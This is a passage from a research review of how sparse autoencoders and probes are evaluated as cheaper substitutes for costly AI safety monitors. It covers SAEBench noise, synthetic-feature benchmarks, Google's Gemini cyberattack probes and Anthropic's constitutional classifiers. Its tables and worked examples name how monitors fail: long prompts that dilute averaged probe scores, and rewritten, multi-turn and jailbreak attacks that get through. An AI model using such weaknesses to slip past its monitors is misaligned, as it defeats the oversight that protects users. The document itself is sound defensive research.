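| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

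The sae-probes test is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which averages out much of the noise. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

A team can reduce the noise by averaging several runs. With three runs for each SAE, the threshold from Chanin's formula falls to about 2.3s. The paper's text gives 1.6s, which is too low for so few runs.

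These thresholds cover only the noise in testing. To measure the effect of retraining, Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. On sparse probing with one latent, the choice of version accounted for 5% of the variance in scores, the starting point for 71%, and fluctuations during training for the rest. A team that trains each version once and picks the one with the highest score would therefore mostly be selecting for a favorable starting point.

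Only seven of the 34 scores in this experiment gave clear evidence of a difference between versions. Four were basic measures such as explained variance and the share of live latents, and the other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents.

### Why scores agree on very different SAEs

Chanin also checked whether the tests ranked SAEs in the same order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation between tests was 0.44 for four very different SAEs (two designs, each at two sparsity levels), but only 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. Even the rankings of the Matryoshka SAEs from sparse probing with one latent and with ten latents had a correlation of −0.4.

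Noise explains much of this. Suppose two SAEs truly differ by 0.10 on each of two tests, and every score has a standard deviation of 0.02. Each test ranks the SAEs correctly more than 99.9% of the time, so the tests almost always agree. If the true difference is only 0.005, each test is right about 57% of the time, and the two tests agree about 51% of the time.

The tests also measure different things, and a small design change can improve the score on one while lowering it on another. The version that trained with one randomly sized inner dictionary at each step scored better on explained variance, while the version with two scored better on sae-probes with five latents. Both results held from all three starting points, so more repeat runs wouldn't change which version did better on each test.

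Each group has only four SAEs, so the correlations are rough, but they suggest that a benchmark will be least helpful when a team wants to replace an SAE with a slightly smaller or less-trained version of the same design. A benchmark is more likely to give a clear result when the substitute is very different.

### Scores that fall during training

An SAE should improve as it trains, so Chanin followed the four very different SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score all improved. TPP and SCR scores fell for all four SAEs when the tests removed 50 or more latents. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR scores also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 points per billion tokens for one and 0.033 for the other.

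Chanin treats these declines as evidence against the tests. The declines could instead reflect a real problem with the SAEs, because absorption might make latents less useful for isolating a concept even as reconstruction improves. To decide between these explanations, researchers need SAEs whose quality they can measure directly.

### Testing the tests on known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial 768-dimensional activations built from 16,384 known features. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Hierarchies of this kind cause absorption.

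For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs and seven sparsity levels. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of true features. The same is probably true of SAEs trained on real models. To measure feature recovery, Chanin paired latents with true features and averaged the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's scores and feature recovery. The sparse-probing tasks used 1, 4 or 16 latents, while TPP and SCR removed 10, 100 or 500.

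| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores tracked feature recovery reasonably well at every setting. TPP scores were unrelated to it at the standard setting of 10 latents. SCR scores tracked it well at that setting, but when the test removed 500 latents, SAEs that recovered features better tended to score worse.

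Chanin also built a perfect SAE by giving it 4,096 true features and their exact strengths. Even at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR. Absorption can't explain this because the perfect SAE has none. On other versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with feature recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each version had only five trained SAEs. The evidence supports Chanin's recommendation to drop both SCR and TPP.

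An SAE can also score almost perfectly on sparse probing when its latents match the true features only moderately well. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although feature recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because the artificial activations don't come from text. Real models may also represent some concepts in more complicated ways than as single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a minimum standard, since an SAE that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to succeed on a real model. That is a good reason to distrust an SAE that fails, but one that passes may still not work on a real model.

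### What remains of the Matryoshka advantage

Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. The absorption result is the most convincing because the margin is large, Jin and colleagues' comparison agrees with it, and the nested design was meant to reduce absorption.

The lead on sparse probing is less secure. Karvonen and colleagues focused on the one-latent version, one of the noisier tests in the audit, and found that SAEs of all designs scored within a narrow range. The lead on RAVEL is large enough to matter, but only if SAEs score well on RAVEL because they find real features, and experiments with partly random SAEs cast doubt on that.

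Tests on artificial data disagree about how well Matryoshka SAEs recover features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they were the best at recovering features and detecting when those features were present, despite their poor reconstructions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, its average similarity to the true features was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, so a team shouldn't expect the Matryoshka design to help under every training setup.

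Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results are also evidence against choosing a slower encoder just because it reconstructs better. SAEs that used matching pursuit, the step-by-step search also used by ITDA, had high explained variance but poor feature recovery. They reduced reconstruction error by exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, which is a good reason to try one in a monitor that relies on a single latent for a broad concept. The evidence for using them for other purposes is much weaker.

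### High explained variance with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they recovered different shares of the features. TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

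The uneven frequency of the features helps explain why recovery was so low. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all feature appearances, so an SAE could explain much of the variance by learning those and approximating the rest. A safety team looking for a rare harm would need features outside that 8%.

The experiment may exaggerate how often real SAEs fail. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, so the artificial features interfere with one another more. But the task was still possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues also left out correlations between features, which they expect would make recovery harder.

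### Partly random SAEs

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that couldn't fully learn. They made three kinds:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the latents' directions stay random, but training can change when each latent fires.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, but training can change the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, the encoder trains normally, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

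If the standard tests measure whether training has found the model's features, ordinary SAEs should do much better than partly random ones. The paper's headline results show only small differences. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

These results come from different kinds of partly random SAE. The probing figure comes from one with a frozen decoder and the RAVEL figure from one with a soft-frozen decoder. The table gives fuller results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

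| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE with a frozen decoder came close to the ordinary SAE on probing with one latent but did much worse on RAVEL. The soft-frozen SAE matched the ordinary SAE on RAVEL but scored 0.126 lower on probing with five latents, a gap about four times the spread between training runs. A team that used both probing and RAVEL would have rejected every partly random SAE in the table.

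Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The tests do measure some benefit from training, but that benefit can be worryingly small on any one test.

### What partly random SAEs still learn

These SAEs are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, training can still change when each latent fires, and sparse probing measures only that. With a frozen encoder, the tester can choose the best of 73,728 random latents for each concept, and some will fit fairly well by chance.

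Soft-frozen SAEs have even more freedom, because each direction can turn up to 37 degrees while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, about 30 times the typical similarity between random directions in Gemma 2 2B. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a latent might not need to be that close to a feature to help detect or change it.

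Ordinary SAEs also seem to make heavy use of their random starting directions. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that much of an SAE's success comes from learning to select useful combinations from a very large set of nearly random directions. They say their results are a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

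Partly random directions matter less for a monitor than for an auditor who claims to have found the model's own features. A monitor only needs latents that fire reliably on the right requests.

### How RAVEL can be repeatable and still mislead

RAVEL had the smallest reliable difference in the audit's table, yet soft-frozen SAEs scored as high on it as ordinary ones. A repeatable benchmark gives the same SAE nearly the same score each time, but those scores can still be consistently wrong.

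In RAVEL, the tester learns from examples which of the SAE's latents to swap. With tens of thousands to choose from, this search can find a combination that works even if no single latent represents the fact being changed. The search will succeed again on the next run, so the score is stable.

Part of the stability also comes from averaging the cause and isolation scores. In Chanin's repeat runs, the two scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average had a standard deviation of 0.001. It would have been about 0.013 if the scores varied independently. When one score rose, the other must have fallen by almost the same amount, as would happen if stronger edits changed both the intended fact and other facts more often.

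Chanin recommends reporting the average and avoiding the noisier parts. The average can hide a failed edit, so it would be better to report both parts, each averaged over several runs.

The average also makes some of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons uninformative, because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 and partly random ones scored 0.48–0.52. These SAEs may have scored similarly only because none of them worked.

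RAVEL does detect cruder failures. When Chanin tested an SAE whose weights were all random, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE had the same effect on RAVEL, but didn't change the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes or automated interpretability, because those three tests measure only when latents activate. So a good score on them is not evidence that changing a latent will have the expected effect on the model.

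### Latents that change between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Just 30% of the latents were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

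Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

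The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the models and dictionary sizes differ. The definition of a match matters too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter rule that pairs each latent with only one other and requires both their encoder and decoder directions to match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, though pairing the latents one-to-one made almost no difference to their results.

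The latents that rarely reappeared mattered less to the model on average. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. Descriptions of these latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

As a group, the unstable latents also covered much the same part of the activation space in each run. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. If a concept lies in that plane, a linear probe on either SAE's reconstructions might detect it, but a monitor built on one latent might stop working when someone retrains the SAE.

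This risk is greater for rare harms than the average results suggest. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a latent for a rare harm could be one of the unstable ones. A team can look for a matching latent in a second SAE and test both latents on the same harmful requests. A match is reassuring but doesn't prove that the latent is complete, because both SAEs could have the same gap from absorption.

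Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by combining latents that reappeared in many training runs, then briefly training the result. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had competitive SAEBench scores. However, the method requires training several SAEs first, which may cancel the savings from using a cheaper tool.

### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. Steering means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They didn't include Matryoshka SAEs.

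For each SAE, they calculated an automated interpretability score from 1,000 latents and tried steering with 100 of them. If a latent represented cake, for example, the steered model should mention cake while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A judge model rated each of these three qualities from 0 to 2. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

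Wang and colleagues then compared every pair of SAEs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Someone who picked the more interpretable SAE from each pair would therefore have picked the better one for steering about 65% of the time.

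The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. At L0s of about 520 and 820, the correlations were slightly negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Many latents have little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with latents chosen for their effect. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and grouped the latents by the size of the change. For each SAE, they kept the group that steered best. Average steering scores more than doubled, from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma 2 9B. The new scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

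After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.082 (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22), and choosing the more interpretable SAE would be right only about 54% of the time. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude from both results that interpretability scores are a poor way to choose an SAE for steering.

Wang and colleagues selected latents for the steering score but used each SAE's average interpretability score, so the second result doesn't mean that interpretable latents are worse for steering. The average may describe the selected latents badly, since interpretability usually varies more within an SAE than between SAEs. Researchers would have to score the most effective latents individually to find out whether they are less interpretable.

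An auditor who wants to change a model's behaviour should therefore choose latents by their measured effects and use descriptions only to find candidates. The study is less relevant to monitoring, because a latent can detect a concept well without being useful for steering.

### Which scores can rule a tool out

A team can reject an SAE that does no better than a random one on a test relevant to its intended use. The random score is often well above zero. Chanin compared a public Gemma 2 2B SAE with an SAE that had random weights and the same average number of active latents, using a shortened version of the benchmark:

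| Test | Random SAE | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.744 | 0.858 |
| sae-probes | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.291 | 0.697 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | −0.002 | 0.208 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.002 | 0.046 |

A probing accuracy of 0.75 is about what an SAE with random weights achieves here. This random SAE needed no training, only a firing threshold set using 20,000 tokens of text. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs are a harder test, but each took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU. A substitute that can't beat them may still detect something useful, but its score isn't evidence that training found the model's own features.

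Poor reconstruction can rule out an SAE if the team plans to run probes on the reconstructions or put them back into the model. Only a large reconstruction error should count, since Matryoshka SAEs can be useful despite slightly worse reconstructions. If the monitor will read a single latent, frequent absorption is a warning, and consistent failure on one kind of harmful request is enough to reject that latent. Low SCR or TPP scores shouldn't rule anything out, because a perfect SAE can score badly on SCR and TPP at its standard setting is unrelated to feature recovery.

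None of these scores can show that a substitute is good enough for a safety decision. An SAE can have high explained variance even if it has missed most of the features, RAVEL can give high scores to nearly random directions, and interpretability scores barely predict which SAE will steer best. Even sae-probes, the most reliable of the tests, covers only 113 ready-made classification tasks, and an SAE could do well on all of them without having a usable latent for nerve agents.

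## Replacing a costly tool in live monitoring

Researchers have used labelled examples of harm to test cheaper substitutes, usually probes, for SAEs and for monitors that are themselves language models. Google and Anthropic have also published results for probes they built to screen real traffic.

### False alarms when harm is rare

In the earlier example of a million exchanges a day, 100 were harmful and nearly all the alerts were false. If only ten are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces:

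harmful exchanges caught = 10 × 95% = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

This monitor's false-positive rate is a tenth of the earlier one's, but still fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts are correct. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the alerts to be correct.

On a balanced test set of a million exchanges, half of them harmful, the same monitor would raise 475,000 correct alerts and only 500 false ones. A team can use such a set to measure recall and the false-positive rate, but it must use the real frequency of the harm to calculate how many false alarms to expect.

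### Screening traffic before the costly tool

A team can also keep the costly tool and run it on less traffic. A cheap screen reads every exchange and forwards the suspicious ones to the costly tool, which makes the decision. If the screen costs c₁ per exchange, the costly tool costs c₂, and the screen forwards 1% of traffic, then:

average cost per exchange = c₁ + 0.01 × c₂

If c₁ is 1 unit and c₂ is 100, the average cost is 2 units, a fiftieth of what running the costly tool on everything would cost. If the screen is a small language model that costs a third as much as the costly tool, the average is about 34 units. The screen accounts for nearly all of that, so forwarding less traffic would save almost nothing.

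Both tools have to flag a harmful exchange for the monitor to catch it. If the screen forwards 98% of harmful exchanges and the costly tool flags 95% of the harmful ones it receives, the combined recall is:

0.98 × 0.95 = 0.93

The 95% applies only to exchanges that the screen forwards. If a team knows only that the costly tool flags 95% of all harmful exchanges, the combined recall could be from 93% to 95%. It is 95% if the costly tool would also have missed everything the screen misses, and 93% if the two never miss the same exchange. A screen with 80% recall limits the whole monitor's recall to 80%, however good the costly tool is.

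False alarms are harder to predict, because the screen forwards exchanges that look harmful, and the costly tool will probably wrongly flag a larger share of them than of all traffic. The screen forwards about 9,990 harmless exchanges in a million. If the costly tool wrongly flagged 0.1% of these, there would be about ten false alarms. At worst, the screen forwards every exchange that the costly tool would have wrongly flagged, and all 1,000 false alarms remain. The team therefore has to measure the costly tool's false-positive rate on forwarded traffic.

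### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, which classify from just 16 or 128 SAE latents, on 113 yes-or-no tasks such as spotting front-page headlines. They expected SAE probes to help when labels were few or unreliable, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn noise.

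They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In most tests, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data, and uses it on new data. They compared a practitioner who had five ordinary methods with one who had those five and SAE probes.

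| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

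The practitioner who had access to SAE probes chose them for some tasks, including 14 of the 113 under normal conditions, but choosing them didn't improve results on average. Even the rarest positives in these tests made up 5% of the examples, making them 5,000 times as common as a harm that occurs ten times in a million.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for the phrase "living room" failed under distribution shift. It identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase. An operator who tested the latent only on English text would not have discovered this failure.

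Earlier work was more encouraging. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that SAE latents made better bioweapon classifiers than raw activations in a few scenarios, though they called raw activations a strong baseline. They used each latent's highest activation in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main tests.

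Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same approach on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read the whole prompt beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. But the ordinary probes were at a disadvantage because they still read only one token. When the comparison included ordinary probes that could also read the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had found a strong baseline.

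Another benchmark, AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), compared methods for detecting concepts in a model's activations and for steering its output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that methods trained on labels often outperform sparse dictionaries.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Most of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks have little to do with safety. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the same comparison on prompts with harmful intent. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some wrapped in jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. For the test on unfamiliar data, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from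 the training set.

An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, SAE probes did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a few meaningful latents would carry over better than thousands of raw numbers.

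The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, whose training text contained no real chat replies. Training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also ran linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which avoids having to choose latents. These probes did worse than a probe on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data reduced the second gap only to 0.039. A team that tested this substitute only on familiar prompts would have thought it performed almost as well as the original probe, when the gap under distribution shift was over 20 times as large.

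Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the SAEs did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it. Or the SAEs may have failed to learn some of the directions that matter. Either way, an operator would get a usable direction from the linear probe but not from the SAEs.

Even an AUC of 0.999 still leaves many false alarms. On average, a harmful prompt scores higher than 99.9% of harmless ones, so about 1,000 in a million harmless prompts would score higher than the harmful one.

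After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although SAEs had helped with the winning probe. While looking at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and similar clues before training the final probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar faults in their own datasets, but showed that they could also find them by checking which ordinary text a linear probe scored highest.

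### Neurons as detectors without labels

A team can't train a probe to detect a new kind of misuse until it has examples of it. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could detect the misuse in the meantime. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and what it added to the model's output.

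These neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but generally better than keyword search or a search for similar passages. They are therefore a reasonable replacement for a keyword filter, but a poor one for a trained probe that already works. A team could also use them to find exchanges for people to label, then train a probe on those labels.

### Google's probes for Gemini

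The comparisons so far used short prompts and modest test sets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to put probes into the versions of Gemini that people use. The probes check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattack requests, which are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and ordinary coding. The reference tools were Gemini models that judged each prompt by following a written instruction.

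The table gives false-positive rates on two kinds of harmless traffic and the share of attacks each monitor missed. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A language model had rephrased the "rewritten" attacks to hide their purpose.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
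|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
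| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The simplest linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. It scores every token and averages the scores, so a long harmless passage dilutes a short harmful one. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (200 − 80) / 100 = 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a 100,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the attack.

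Using the highest score instead of the average solves that problem, but a long prompt has many more places where harmless text might score highly by chance. If each position had a one-in-ten-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the rest, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger one 0.01% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 9% of the time. The second linear probe in the table does roughly this, using the highest value of a moving average. It missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

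The selected probe is a compromise that passes each activation through a small neural network, averages the results over windows of ten tokens, with more weight on tokens it has learned to treat as important, and takes the highest average. The idea of using the highest window came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* by McKenzie and colleagues (2025), which Kramár and colleagues cite as evidence that probes can reliably identify high-stakes conversations.

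Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short prompts. They also tested an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token as well. When trained on long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training was 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. On the test data, this error was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures support their statement that the probes are comparable to language models, but not their stronger claim that the probes perform better. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

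The selected probe and Flash perform similarly on average, but their errors differ widely by type of input. The probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash did and about a quarter as many known jailbreaks. It also wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate short security questions, compared with 14% for Flash. But it missed about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks, and flagged more than twice as many ordinary coding requests. An operator whose users mostly hold conversations with many turns would lose a good deal of protection by switching to the probe.

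Neither monitor could block exchanges by itself on a service where harm is rare. The selected probe, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%, would raise 7,000 false alarms per million exchanges, and Flash would raise 3,000. False-positive rates might be lower on general traffic, because the test requests were all about coding, which made them more like the harmful ones.

The two tools did better together. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's verdict when its score was very low or very high, and sent the prompts in between to Flash. The error was lowest when they sent about 8% of prompts. They still got a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, which means sending about 2% of prompts, since the probe costs almost nothing to run. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

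All these attacks came from fixed test sets. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor, and every figure in the table is likely to be worse against an attacker who can keep trying.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has tested a series of monitors against people paid to defeat them. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first, which used one language model to check prompts and another to check replies, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This monitor added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

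In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the monitor more robust and then greatly reduced the compute it needed. They first replaced the two checks with one language model that reads the prompt and reply together, because some harmful replies look harmless without the prompt. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the previous system.

They next put a smaller language model in front as a screen. It cost about a third as much as the main classifier and forwarded about 10% of traffic. Taking the main classifier's cost as 1, the formula gives:

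1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The screen accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. To save much more, they needed a screen that used less compute, so they replaced the small language model with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the model it protects. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. With the screen's compute close to zero and 5.5% of traffic forwarded, the total falls from 0.43 to 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction they report.

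The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the previous generation. A serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
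| Small language model as screen | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe as screen | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of serious attacks, but testers found only one, which is too few to show that it is safer. If it were as vulnerable as the system that screens with a small language model, testers would find one serious attack or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and payments for testers changed. Still, the results make it unlikely that the probe greatly reduced robustness.

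Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first system. But refusals rose from about 360 to 500 per million exchanges compared with the system that used a small language model as its screen. If only ten in a million exchanges were harmful, at least 490 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes. A team would have to decide whether an eightfold saving in compute justifies the extra 140 refusals per million.

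These refusal rates for the final system come from a trial in which the monitor scored a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside normal operation. Recall on such traffic is unknown because nobody has labelled all the harmful exchanges in it.

Cunningham and colleagues measured detection separately, on about 7,000 attack attempts by testers whose work they had kept out of training. They set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small language model and almost as few as the main classifier. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

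Averaging the scores of the probe and the main classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the main classifier with the small language model. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the main classifier's than the small language model's were, so the probe could correct more of the main classifier's mistakes. When an exchange is forwarded, the final system bases its decision on both scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe's and 45% to the main classifier's.

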